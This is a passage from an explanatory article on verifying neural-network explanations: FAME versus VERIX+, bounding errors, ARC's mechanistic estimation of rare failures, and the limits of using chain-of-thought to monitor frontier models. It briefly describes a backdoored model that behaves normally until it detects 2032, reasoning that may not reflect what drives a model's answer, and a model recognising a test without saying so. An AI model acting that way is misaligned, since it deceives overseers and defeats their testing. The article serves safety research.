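In one of their examples, there are two wrong classes with budgets of 10 and 20. Removing three features from the explanation would use 2, 7 and 3 of the first budget and 8, 4 and 3 of the second. FAME starts by removing the feature whose largest share of any budget is smallest. This is the third feature, which uses 30% of the first budget. The first feature is next, with a largest share of 40%, bringing the totals to 5 and 11. Removing the second feature too would raise the first total to 12, which is over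 budget, so that feature stays in the explanation. Finding the best possible selection is NP-hard when there are several wrong classes, but on the team's networks this simple rule came within nine features of the best selection on average.

The bounds are loose at first because they allow every feature to change. FAME therefore limits how many features may vary at once, frees the features it can, and computes new bounds for the smaller range. On a convolutional network for digits, repeating these steps reduced the average explanation from 190 pixels to 122.

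Boumazouza's team compared FAME with VERIX+, the leading earlier method, and then used VERIX+ with an exact verifier to remove any features that FAME had kept unnecessarily. The table gives the average number of features and average time in seconds.

| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 | 225 in 8.8 | 224 in 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 | 122 in 5.6 | 114 in 33.8 |
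| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 | 333 in 5.3 | 333 in 9.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 | 322 in 7.4 | 322 in 138.1 |

The exact verifier removed about one feature from the first network's explanations, nine from the second's and almost none from the others. The team also reports a "distance to minimality" of 44 features for the first network and 104 for the second. But the same figures appear in its results as the size of the candidate set, which seems to be the number of features still in doubt before the exact check, so the measured gap is much smaller. A minimal explanation is not always the shortest. On the convolutional traffic sign network, FAME's explanations were shorter than the minimal ones VERIX+ found on its own.

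These four networks were small. The team also tested a deeper design, ResNet-2B, a compact network for CIFAR-10 photographs whose layers add their results to a copy of their input. The radius was 2/255, or about 0.008. Exact methods ran out of time or memory, so the team could not measure how far FAME's explanations were from a true minimal one. A single round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds took about 32 minutes per picture and freed 476 pixels, so more than half remained in the explanation.

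For the complete procedure, the team reports a lower average of 241 freed pixels. The last step can only free more pixels, so either one of the two averages is wrong or they describe different pictures. The paper does not explain the difference. ResNet-2B is also not the largest network with verified explanations. Judging by its layer sizes, it has fewer than 10,000 units, far fewer than the seven-layer network De Palma's team used.

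### How small errors ruin a proof of accuracy

Accuracy bounds don't require a query for every feature, but they have to limit the effect of everything the explanation leaves out. In a deep network, each layer can magnify errors from the previous layer.

Suppose we explain a layer as copying its 100 input numbers, when it actually multiplies them by the identity matrix plus an error of 0.01 or −0.01 in every entry. If all the inputs are 1, all the outputs should be 1 under this explanation. Each real output also includes the sum of 100 small errors. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1 in size. But a proof that uses only the size of the errors must cover the case where they all have the same sign, so it can only bound the sum by 100 × 0.01 = 1.

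With several such layers in a row, the worst case doubles the numbers each time, while the typical error grows slowly:

| Layers | Typical error in an output | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1,023 |

If the network's answer stays right whenever the error is below 1, it will almost certainly be right with four layers. The proof can't establish this because it has to allow for an error of 15. Multiplying the matrices together would give the actual error, but the proof is short only because it leaves out this multiplication.

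This is why the accuracy bound became trivial when researchers separately simplified several matrices in the networks that find the largest of four numbers. They suspect that the way the errors from these simplifications cancel often has no short explanation. If so, a better description of the algorithm would not fix the proof.

### Estimates that hold typically

One remedy is to treat whatever is unexplained as random until someone finds a reason not to, instead of assuming the worst. This produces an estimate of how the model behaves, which may be wrong. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, is developing such estimates mainly because sampling can't detect very rare failures. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

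The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowledge of a model's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe occurs only if three conditions hold at once, and each has a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

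The Center's central conjecture is that a suitable explanation always makes it possible to do at least as well as sampling. For a model *M* and a chosen tolerance ε, the estimate should satisfy

(estimate − average output of M)² ≤ ε² × (variance of M's output),

and computing it should take no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the model 1/ε² times. This is the squared error one would expect from a random sample of that size. To keep the explanation from simply stating the answer, the full version adds a second input to the model and requires accurate estimates, on average, for random values of it.

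The estimate also has to be "mechanistic", a term the Center has not formally defined. Roughly, it may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a model returns 1 on 100 test inputs, and the only argument about its average output suggests that the average is 0. A sampling estimate would be 1, while a mechanistic estimate would count those 100 inputs as 1 and all the others as 0. A different mechanistic estimate would require a structural reason why the model returns 1.

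The verifier in the S₅ study returns a true bound even if someone submits a false explanation. The conjecture requires only that a good explanation exists, so it offers no protection against a false one. The explanation may also be as large as the network and as hard to understand, so a doctor or regulator could use the estimate but not check the reasons for it.

### What the Alignment Research Center has shown

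The clearest result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate a network's average output from its weights without running any inputs through it. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

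For example, suppose a single unit computes max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, the weighted sum also follows the standard normal distribution, and the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The average of 10,000 random runs would typically be off by about 0.006.

In later layers, the sums are only roughly normal, and the units' outputs are related to one another. The algorithm therefore summarizes the distribution by its cumulants up to a chosen order *K* and passes these from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the real distribution departs from it.

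Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a strict enough tolerance, their best algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The theorem covers units that apply a polynomial instead of max(0, *z*). It concerns the average error over random choices of weights, so a particular network could have a much larger error.

The experiments used networks with max(0, *z*) units in layers of 256. With two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, they did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4.

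The team also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30%. A sample of 5,695 runs has only about a 1% chance of containing such an event, so the estimate from sampling would usually be zero. The algorithm continued to beat the alternatives until the events were nearly 100 times rarer than that.

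But a network with random weights doesn't perform any task. Training selects weights that work together, and their errors and effects may not cancel as those of random weights would. In the watermark model, for example, training produced units that respond to one small mark, and an estimate that treated their weights as random could miss that response. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable as the weights stopped being random.

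The plan for trained networks is to record each piece of structure as it forms during training and feed it to the estimator. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that the Center doesn't have a full method for finding structure, describing it or using it to improve an estimate, and has not yet fully understood even one nontrivial example. The researcher writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

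There is also a theoretical reason to observe training as well as examine the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to rewrite a program so that studying its code reveals, in any practical amount of time, nothing more than running it would. If someone disguised a network this way, analysing its weights would be hopeless, but a record of its training might still show what it had learned.

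### Models built to be explained

Developers can also choose a model that is easier to explain in the first place. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ).

A graph of each part shows everything the model does, so the explanation is faithful for every input. Sufficient explanations are also easy to find. Suppose a lender approves any score of at least 0, and an applicant scores 5. Changing the applicant's income could lower the score by at most 4, savings by at most 2, and age by at most 1. Savings and age together can lower it by at most 3, so {income} is a sufficient explanation. FAME uses the same kind of budget, but here the reductions are exact because the features don't interact.

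An additive model can't represent interactions. In the lending program that returns the smaller of two ratings, for example, raising the income rating from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output if the savings rating is 1, but nothing if the savings rating is 0. An additive model has to add the same amount in both cases. This limitation may be acceptable for a credit score, but a single pixel means little without its neighbours, so a model that added up separate pixel scores could not recognise a cloudy patch by its shape.

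Another approach keeps the interactions and trains the network to provide a sufficient explanation along with each prediction. Boumazouza and colleagues cite a method of this kind by Bassan, Eliav and Gur. Training can reward the network for choosing small sets of features that keep its prediction the same, but this does not prove that a set is sufficient, and the set may fail on inputs that training never covered. A verifier could check a proposed set with one query, whereas finding a set by deletion takes one query per feature. That query can still time out on a large network, and it would not show that the set is minimal.

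### Statistical guarantees for explanations

Researchers can also accept a probabilistic guarantee based on sampling. Suppose someone claims that one unit in an X-ray network is active exactly when the film shows a chest drain. Researchers can test this claim like a classifier, because it implies a prediction for each film about whether the unit will be active. The inequality that applies to test scores applies here too, so checking 738 random films gives the rate of agreement to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

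People usually search many descriptions and keep the one that fits best, so they need the same correction as developers who keep the best of many models. For 1,000 descriptions, the correction raises the number of films needed to about 2,120, which is practical for a network of any size. But high agreement may mean little. If drains appear on 1% of films and the unit detects them perfectly, the description "never active" is right 99% of the time. A useful test must therefore measure agreement separately on films where the unit is active and films where it is not.

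Like a test score, the guarantee holds only for the kind of films in the sample. It also covers only what the unit responds to, not how the network uses that response. The attention head that responded to text in the corner of X-rays could have passed such a test, even though switching it off did not visibly change how the text affected the diagnosis.

### Whether a short explanation has to be wrong somewhere

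A more general argument seems to limit every method. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If an explanation is a program shorter than the model's Kolmogorov complexity, its output must differ from the model's on at least one input.

The argument is valid, but it implies less than it seems to because the comparison is with the shortest program for the model, not with the number of weights. The formula for each S₅ network contains about 46,000 numbers, yet a few lines of code that combine two rearrangements give the same answer as a perfectly accurate network for all 14,400 pairs. A short explanation can therefore be completely correct about which answer such a network gives, though it would not reproduce all the scores behind the answers.

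The argument also doesn't show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong. Suppose someone altered the lung model to give the opposite answer for one arbitrary film. A complete description would have to specify that film, which could take a lot of text. The short description "responds to cloudy patches" would miss this exception but remain as accurate as before on every other film. The omission matters little if the film never occurs, but it is serious if an attacker planted the exception and intends to use it.

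The argument also doesn't apply to explanations that describe only part of a model's behaviour. The rule "If the mark is present, the answer is pneumonia" can be exactly true of a complicated model because it doesn't cover other films. A proof of accuracy can also allow differences between the explanation and the model that are too small to change the answer. So a short explanation can avoid false claims, but it may leave out the case that matters.

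### What exists for frontier language models

None of these methods has been used to prove an accuracy bound, or to prove that an explanation is sufficient, for a frontier language model (one of the most capable in use). The largest network in De Palma's study has about 17 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion, about 10,000 times as many. The closest results for language models are limits, one layer at a time, on how far a description of GPT-2's activity can differ from the real activity. There are also certificates that a circuit search would return nearly the same circuit if a few examples changed, but neither kind of result shows that the model's answers are right.

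Besides the obstacle of size, De Palma and colleagues point out that current verifiers work best on plain networks of max(0, *z*) units, and that extending them to language would require substantial changes because words are discrete. The word "not" can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, so a guarantee for small numerical changes may cover no other sentence that a person could write.

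Proofs and estimates of average behaviour also need a precise description of the inputs, but nobody can write down the distribution of questions that people will ask a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center proposes to learn the distribution from examples and analyse the model mechanistically, though it has done little concrete work on this.

Sampling does give guarantees for models of this size, with the limits that apply to any test. To find out why a model behaves as it does, developers rely partly on the reasoning that many models write before they answer. This reasoning is easy to read and may reveal a plan or a misunderstanding that doesn't appear in the final answer. But no theorem guarantees that the written steps determined the answer. A language model that examines X-rays could write about cloudy patches in the lungs while its diagnosis depended on the watermark.

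Developers can test such a case by painting over the mark or editing the written steps, then checking whether the answer changes. A failed test can show that the reasoning is misleading, but a passed test covers only the changes they tried. They also can't conclude that a model didn't recognise a test just because it didn't mention it.
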